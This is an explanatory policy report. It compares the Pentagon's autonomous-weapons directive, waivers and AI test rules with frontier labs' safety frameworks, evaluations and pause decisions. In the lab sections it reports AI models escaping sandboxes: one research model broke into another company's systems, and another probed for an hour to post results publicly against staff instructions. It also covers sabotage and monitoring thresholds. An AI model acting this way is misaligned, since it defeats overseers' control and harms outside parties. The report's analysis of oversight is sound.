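For general-purpose AI, the directive's exclusions matter more than anything in the review. If officials decide that a language model used to draft strike plans is not a weapon system, neither the senior review nor the directive's rules on testing and design apply to it. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, so an AI system that broke into enemy networks and disabled them on its own wouldn't need the three signatures, however much damage it did. Labs test their models for very similar abilities before release.

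CSIS argues that this reading is too narrow. The directive's definition depends on whether something can select and engage targets, and doesn't mention physical form. Software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones and orders them to attack could fit that definition, yet people still apply it to the drone or the munition. CSIS wants the Pentagon to say explicitly that the definition includes software. That would cover a program that runs attacks by itself, but might not cover one that only recommends targets to an officer, since the officer would still make the choice. Just Security also finds it unclear where the directive places AI agents that plan operations alongside human staff.

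The military already uses software of this kind for much of its targeting. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Even if officers approved every attack, software was shaping what they saw and how fast they had to decide, which the directive barely addresses.

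The British Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, published in November 2024, cover AI throughout British defence, including software that isn't part of any weapon. A language model that suggested targets would therefore fall under them. JSP 936 also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation. The American directive covers fewer systems, but it specifies which three officials must approve them and at which two points. Both are departmental policies rather than legislation.

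### The public record

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first came out, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense later suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and dangerous enough to need the review, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that were. The exemptions make the first explanation quite plausible, because the autonomous weapons the United States was known to have were mostly defences against missiles and aircraft.

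Officials have said less since the 2023 revision. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" and that staff were putting the new version's rigour into practice, but said the details were classified. The remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered review, but it could mean only that the review process was operating. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security said it knew of no reports that the military had authorised offensive lethal autonomous weapons, or of any Pentagon statement ruling this out.

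Nobody outside the government can therefore name a weapon that the officials have approved, rejected or excused from review. The public has to judge the review almost entirely by the written policy, although the lack of public information doesn't show that the review is weak.

### Waivers and reports to Congress

Any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary to waive a review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date for waivers or require anyone to hold the missed review later.

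The waiver lifts only the requirement for senior approval and the checks that go with it. The duties to test each weapon and obtain a legal review appear in other parts of the directive. On a plain reading, the deputy secretary could waive the three signatures for the drone but would still need other authority to skip its tests.

Congress has used its annual defence act to make it gradually harder to use the waiver unnoticed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces these changes. The act for fiscal year 2024 required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons, which must include any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons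 for the waiver and its expected duration.

The notice must be unclassified, but it can have a classified annex, and nothing requires the committees to publish it. The Pentagon also doesn't have to tell them if a waiver runs past its expected end. Basumallik and colleagues recommend an update whenever that happens, and regular updates on waivers with no end date, because a waiver from an earlier year might not show up in the annual reports. Even with those additions, Congress would normally hear about a waiver only after the Pentagon had issued it. Members could then hold hearings or cut funding, but the weapon might already be in use by then.

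### Critics and defenders of the directive

Human Rights Watch's main objection is that the directive doesn't prohibit any autonomous weapons. The three officials can approve any lawful autonomous weapon, including one that targets people, and the deputy secretary can waive their review. The group wants a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people, with rules for other autonomous weapons. It also notes that the directive applies only to the Pentagon, not to the police, border agencies or the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

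Pentagon officials don't really dispute that the directive permits these weapons, and they see it as a way to develop them responsibly. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and a Department of Defense news article described the policy as fundamentally sound. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without explaining how to get one, and that the new version set out the process. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association agreed that this made things easier for programme managers, and saw it as a signal that they could go ahead.

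The US government also argues that autonomy could save civilians. According to an official 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, automated target recognition can allow more accurate strikes with less collateral damage. That could be true of a well-tested weapon that troops use in the right place, but not of the loitering munition over a busy road, and the senior review exists partly to tell the two cases apart.

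A ban would be simpler to enforce than a case-by-case review, since a reporter or an inspector who found a prohibited weapon would know at once that it broke the rule. But a ban would also rule out any weapon that might have turned out to be safer than the alternatives. The Pentagon could respond to the criticism of secrecy without facing this trade-off by publishing the number of reviews, rejections and waivers each year. It wouldn't have to name any weapons, and outsiders would at least know whether anyone was using the process.

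### The overdue rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive, due by 3 September. The White House memorandum required officials to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while maintaining rigorous testing, so it could justify either a looser directive or a stricter one. Defense Secretary Hegseth had already indicated that he preferred a looser one. In a January memo on AI strategy, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

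The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine combat veteran. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an allied country would expel American forces. He also asked how the new policy would handle targeting advice from AI software, which the current one largely omits. He wanted answers by 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz was less concerned. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the central role of human decisions into law.

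The Pentagon had published no new version by early December, though an unpublished revision may exist. The Pentagon would have to tell the defence committees about a revision within 30 days, but no law requires it to publish one, and the White House memorandum called for a classified annex. Meanwhile, plans for using autonomous weapons have moved faster than the rules for approving them. Under the memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October.

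Congress may settle some of this in the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The House and Senate drafts that Basumallik and colleagues compared in July were quite different. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, and would require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate draft would write the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that operators can supervise and stop these weapons, and that the weapons have fail-safes for manual control and record how they chose their targets. It would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and would set up a repository for incidents and near misses.

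These requirements would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific, although most of them describe the machine rather than how carefully a person must think before using it. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so its supporters evidently don't see the review as a way to keep these weapons out of service.

Neither draft had become law by late October. If the Senate's version passes, a defence secretary will no longer be able to abolish the senior review by signing a new directive. But Basumallik and colleagues found that the draft doesn't directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still excuse a weapon from the review in an emergency.

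## How frontier labs decide to develop and release a model

At a frontier lab, the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough also run the company that built it and hopes to sell it, whereas the three officials in a Pentagon senior review don't run the programme they are judging. The executives follow a safety framework that the company wrote itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, so their exact wording matters more than that of an ordinary company policy.

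### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The latest edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. It has capability thresholds for four dangers:

1. A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
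2. A model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to invent new weapons of this kind.
3. People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

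The third danger is most likely to arise inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successor's training or with evidence about its own safety.

The fourth threshold has been difficult to define, and Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

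Anthropic gives an example of progress doubling in speed. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing. Two such years are worth 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, so progress has doubled in speed if developers achieve an 81-fold gain in one year. The threshold isn't crossed if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

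For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. If the imaginary language model could automate Anthropic's research, the company plans to keep records of all critical development work, search them for signs of trouble, examine the model's behaviour and publish a risk report that at least one outside party has reviewed. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to its industry recommendations. It could therefore cross its highest threshold and carry on without making that argument, unless it was clearly ahead of its rivals or they had all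 made such arguments themselves.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, normally receive the report after these two have approved it. Both bodies must also approve it if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models.

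The same two executives propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in September 2026. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. Broadly, a High model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one opens up new routes. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

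OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy because the condition on development doesn't depend on what rivals are doing. But neither OpenAI's "sufficiently" nor the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence" is defined by a number.

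OpenAI staff write one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both. According to OpenAI, the group then estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. Top leadership can reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees these decisions. The advisory group therefore has less power than any one official in a senior review, each of whom has a veto.

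### Google DeepMind's critical levels

Google released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. It defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The previous version covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the acceleration of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The new version merges the last two categories, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for manipulation.

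When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google mainly responds by tightening security to prevent theft of the model and by limiting what users can do with it. The newsletter's analysis is favorable about a tougher security standard in version 3.1 and a new category of capability levels. It is less favorable about the new governance section, which it describes as thin, and about how much the framework still relies on the company's own judgment. More is publicly known about who makes the final decision at Anthropic or OpenAI than at Google.

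### OpenAI's reviews between training, staff use and release

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's research models escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then tightened its requirements and set them out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the new requirements divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Staff must complete a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

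If OpenAI were training the imaginary language model, researchers would run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and tools it can reach. Further barriers would separate it from the internet. OpenAI relies on containment because it doesn't think anyone can yet depend on a model's good behaviour alone. Some research is also riskier than public use, because the model may not have finished its safety training and researchers may run it on a much larger scale. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids.

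Next, employees would start using the model in their ordinary work. It could then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Before allowing this, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replay records of past programming work to see how it behaves. They also check how easy it is to monitor, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons must also be in place, with the same settings as for the public.

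In the last review before release, staff run more evaluations, attack the model's safeguards with automated tools and re-examine the alarms it set off during internal use. The most capable models also go to outside testers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside organisations work on the company's premises.

OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model if the evidence isn't good enough. No other lab has come as close to the Pentagon's two rounds of approval, and OpenAI's process goes further in one way, because the US Army can try out a prototype drone without senior review. But 日本時事新聞 reported only that the Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decision at each stage, whereas the Pentagon's three officials must.

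OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power. For now, OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. Its staff therefore have to argue for a model's safety, but not yet to the standard an aircraft maker must meet.

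### Which decisions the rules cover

A lab that checks its models only before release could still have a dangerous one running inside the company for months. All three labs now have some rules for earlier stages, but these are uneven:

| Lab | Training | Use by staff | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions; firm promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing | Staff review models beforehand; the company publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that one is significantly riskier than earlier models | The company publishes an analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed |
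| OpenAI | Critical models need safeguards; frontier training takes place without internet access | A safety review comes before the model leaves its closed environment | A second safety review; High models need safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Staff watch for critical levels throughout a model's life | A safety case comes before large-scale use of models that could automate AI research | A safety case comes before the launch of a model that has reached a critical level |

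The 30-day rule requires Anthropic to disclose a risk, but it doesn't stop employees from using the model in the meantime. The check on that use is the internal review, which Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers in its own section. The report also covers an unreleased model, and the policy requires Anthropic to include any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This threshold is sensible because a lab could hand much of its research to such a model without selling it.

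OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with American and European law, and it applies to models OpenAI has released. It applies to internal models only in some cases, and then only to the risk that they get around human oversight. The voluntary November reviews therefore cover more of OpenAI's internal work than the framework does.

None of the labs has a full equivalent of the Pentagon's approval before formal development. Lab staff can't easily judge a model that early, because they learn what it can do only by training it. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents before a training run *continues* addresses this quite well, since researchers can examine a partly trained model.

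### Models that labs have held back

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first major model to ship with stronger safeguards under one of these frameworks. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it added filters and tighter security, which it calls ASL-3. About a week before the release, it had narrowed the security requirements. According to its change log, the standard would no longer cover sophisticated insiders because Anthropic judged that these dangers didn't require protection against them. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before it applied.

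In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company went beyond its own framework in restricting the model. OpenAI now also limits its strongest cybersecurity and biology tools to defenders and researchers it has vetted.

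*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, is OpenAI's first detailed account of withdrawing a model from its own staff. The model could work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one test only on the company's internal messaging service, but the test's standard instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model took an hour to find a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from this and similar failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then restored limited access. The existing evaluations had missed the problem, and the damage was contained because the first deployment was small.

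The framework had a clearer effect on Astra, OpenAI's next major model. In August, the company warned that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and paused some training. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had become the first model to reach the threshold, and required stronger safeguards for its development and release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing cost of these controls during development at 20%.

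Anthropic, by contrast, said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

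On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to make sure that safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development. A pause on general release doesn't stop the company from training more models or using them itself.

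None of these cases involves Google DeepMind. It may have held back less than other labs, or it may only publish less about its decisions. Unlike earlier versions of its framework, version 3.1 came out without a press release.

The labs' record of restraint is far more public than the Pentagon's, but most of the evidence comes from the companies, which benefit from looking careful. Only some of the restraint followed from a threshold a lab had set in advance. The rest came after a failure or because executives thought it wise, and other executives might have decided differently.

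### The promise that Anthropic dropped

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. This commitment applied regardless of what other labs did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer included the commitment.

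Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on all AI developers together. If the careful companies stopped and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) said it also wanted to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent, which is why it added the regular risk reports.

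Three narrower commitments took the place of the old one:

- If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
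- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These commitments don't cover the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, though the old promise would have. A revision in April clarified that Anthropic might still pause in other situations, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so. That wording is honest about Anthropic's intentions, but rivals, customers and governments can't rely on it when making plans.

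OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework update that it, too, might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic has a better internal check on such reasoning, because its board and trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

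In November, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement in which leading figures condemned the company for a "reckless race" towards self-improving AI. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, shared the criticism. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported the criticism alongside the news that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

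Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are so great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop, he wrote, if it ever came to believe that they could not. But he also argued that the industry has to slow down, and proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company had already promised a policy framework on the pace of development.

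Anthropic is right that one company can't make the world safe by stopping, but every leading lab can make the same argument. OpenAI's leaders do, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of their proposal. They want all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds, because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. They have not yet said exactly where the first threshold should be. Common rules would largely answer Anthropic's objection to its old promise. Until such rules exist, individual promises are still worth having, because a company that is free to continue may do so when a rival is about to overtake it.

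Anthropic had also loosened its policy before the February rewrite. In October 2024, it doubled the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made staff prioritize how often they tested over how well. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. Each change had a plausible reason, since rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit staff to work that no longer makes anyone safer. But Anthropic benefited from the looser rules and also judged whether its reasons for them were good enough.

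### What holds a lab to its framework

Labs don't need anything like the Pentagon's waiver. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and decides with the chief executive whether the evidence is adequate. Anthropic now asks for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of controls, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a decision broke the policy. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

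A lab can also rewrite an inconvenient rule, and more easily than the Pentagon can. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between late February and early July 2026, whereas the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 once in its first eleven years. Not all of Anthropic's changes favoured the company. Since April, for example, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Changes to the lab's rules are also easier to notice, because Anthropic promises to publish every new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of changes, while a defence secretary can change policy through a memo that the public never sees.

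Anthropic also lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, and they don't have to report to the officer in charge of it. The company promises to investigate, to protect them from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether staff have followed the main procedures, but not whether their decisions were sound. The policy sets no penalties, so any consequences for a chief executive who ignored it would have to come from the board, the staff, the press or, in some places, the law.

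## What has to be shown before use: military tests and lab evaluations

Officials in a senior review and executives at a lab both rely on test results, so the quality of the tests limits the quality of their decisions. *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the Pentagon's main rules for operational tests of AI systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including highly secret ones, however the Pentagon buys them.

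Testers of the tank-hunting drone begin with a plan, which must include a data card and a model card. The data card explains where the training images came from and how people labelled them, and the model card describes what the target recogniser can and can't do. The plan must also explain how testers will test the drone's safety and how well it works with operators, and which results they must recheck once it is in service.

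The plan must include scores such as accuracy, recall and precision, and these can point in opposite directions. Take the loitering munition that picks out 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks:

| Score | Valley with 20 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles | Road with 2 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all vehicles it classifies correctly | 96.3% | 99.0% |
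| Recall: share of the tanks it finds | 95% | 95% |
| Precision: share of the vehicles it picks out that really are tanks | 99.5% | 27.5% |

The munition's accuracy is higher over the road, even though almost three-quarters of the vehicles it picks out there are civilian. Civilian traffic is so heavy that classifying most of it correctly is enough for a high score. A plan that gave only accuracy would hide the main danger, so the manual sensibly calls for further measures that suit the mission.

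However, the manual doesn't set a passing score. Developers may retrain the model until it meets the programme's own performance requirements, which could be undemanding.

### A test set the developer never sees

The manual's best idea is to keep some of the test data from the model's developers. Developers train the recogniser on one set of images and use a second to adjust its settings. They share a third with the testers so that both sides measure performance in the same way. The fourth, called the independent test set, contains no examples from the others, and testers must not share it with the developers.

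Testing a recogniser on fresh images gives a fairer result, even when everyone is honest. If engineers try 50 versions on familiar images and keep the one with the best score, they have partly selected for luck.

The independent set must represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs and include examples unlike the training data. It should also grow over time. For example, a tester who knew that the retrained munition confused combine harvesters with tanks could add harvesters to the set and test whether the next version did better.

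Testers also need to see how the developers built the model. Under the manual, testers help the programme manager write contracts that give them access to the training data, the model's learned parameters and the training methods.

The withheld test now has a civilian version. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, unveiled a platform that grades AI models in selected areas on exclusive data.

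### From the recogniser to the whole drone

A recognition model that works well on its own can still perform badly in a weapon. For example, engineers may have to compress it to fit the drone's small computer, which can change its outputs. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires testing the model together with the rest of the system and its operators. Testers examine whether operators can predict what the drone will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time.

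The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the Pentagon, developed a dogfighting AI that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. When the agency moved it to a real aircraft, safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel behaviour that had excited the researchers. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security tells the story in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says the pilots often stepped in too early because they distrusted the unfamiliar tactics. Whether or not the pilots were right to step in, the simulator hadn't revealed the problem because nobody's life was at risk there.

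Testers must also attack the AI as an enemy would. They might poison the training data by adding mislabelled images, or disguise a tank so that the AI fails to recognise it. Under the manual, they also question the system and try to extract information from it.

Testing continues after fielding. The programme manager must set criteria for retesting and monitor the drone for changes such as a new sensor or images that no longer resemble the training data. Testers must also support ways to switch off a misbehaving system or return to an earlier version. Directive 3000.09 already requires some testing after every change. But the manual lets each programme decide which changes call for another operational test, so a manager who never thought about farm machinery could easily write criteria that miss the harvesters.

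Updates may also come too fast for this process. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has said they may arrive "in hours and days, not months and years". He suggested qualifying people in combat units to test updates, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, because a central facility would be too slow in a war. That approach could keep the software current, but the testers would then report to the commander who is waiting for the weapon.

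### The AI that the manual leaves out

The manual's greatest weakness is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI" or other advanced types of AI. It therefore covers the drone's recogniser, but neither a drone that learned its manoeuvres by trial and reward nor the language model that drafts strike plans.

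The Pentagon promised to update the manual once test methods for these types matured, but doesn't appear to have done so. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of its policies, includes documents from 2026 but still shows the manual with its original date and no changes.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams on the earlier stage of testing, during development, has a similar gap. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can change the output. This also makes it hard for testers to generalise from the cases they tried. The guidebook recommends that testers join the project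 early and supplement physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to check what software can do.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is using generative AI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department added Grok and ChatGPT to its portal in August. Much of this use is presumably office work, and Wallin warns against testing a personnel system as if it were a weapon. But a chatbot that staff adopt to write emails can soon help with more serious decisions.

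Congress ordered a partial remedy in section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). By 1 June 2027, a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security and ethical principles, and the team must vary the level of assessment with the risk of the final use. Assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems are due by 1 January 2028.

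Basumallik and colleagues see several weak points. Congress set no minimum level of performance, and labs release new frontier models many times a year, so several generations could be released before the framework is ready. A "major" system also needs at least 500 users a year within the department, and the definition excludes research systems not deployed for operations. A model that helps 40 officers choose targets could miss the user threshold, while a popular tool for summarising meetings would meet it. Under the same act, the intelligence agencies must set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, as Lawfare points out.

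A framework will also need suitable tests. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that the number of studies on benchmarks for language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% dealt with defence. Most of that 2% concerned cyberattacks and biosecurity, which labs already test for. Far fewer examined whether a model can help plan a lawful operation when intelligence is unreliable.

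Pentagon programmes don't always follow existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included weapons (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's tenets of responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*).

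Ten cases can't represent the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026 (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*). The tenets are also broader than the test manual, so the answers don't prove that anyone skipped a required test, but they do suggest that the written rules are stricter than the practice. The office that oversees these principles was short-staffed too. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that three of the office's ten positions were filled in February.

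### Who may accept a known danger

Tests can show how often something goes wrong, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. For accidents, the Pentagon has a detailed method in MIL-STD-882E, a safety standard from 2012. Engineers list the hazards of a system, then rate how severe each one could be and how likely it is during the system's life. A grid turns the two ratings into a level of risk:

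| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic accident could cause death or permanent total disability. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, and a marginal one could make someone miss a day of work. In the standard's example figures for likelihood, "occasional" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, "remote" means between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and "improbable" means anything rarer.

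The level of risk determines who may accept it. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a serious one has to go to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and a high one to the top acquisition official of the service. A representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree to serious and high risks.

Suppose the drone could mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy tank. That mistake could kill people, so it is classed as catastrophic. If engineers put the likelihood at 1 in 500 over the drone's life, the risk is high and the Army's acquisition executive has to decide whether to accept it. If improvements cut the likelihood to 1 in 5,000, the risk is serious and the decision moves down a level. Even at 1 in 10 million, the risk is still medium, so somebody has to sign off on it.

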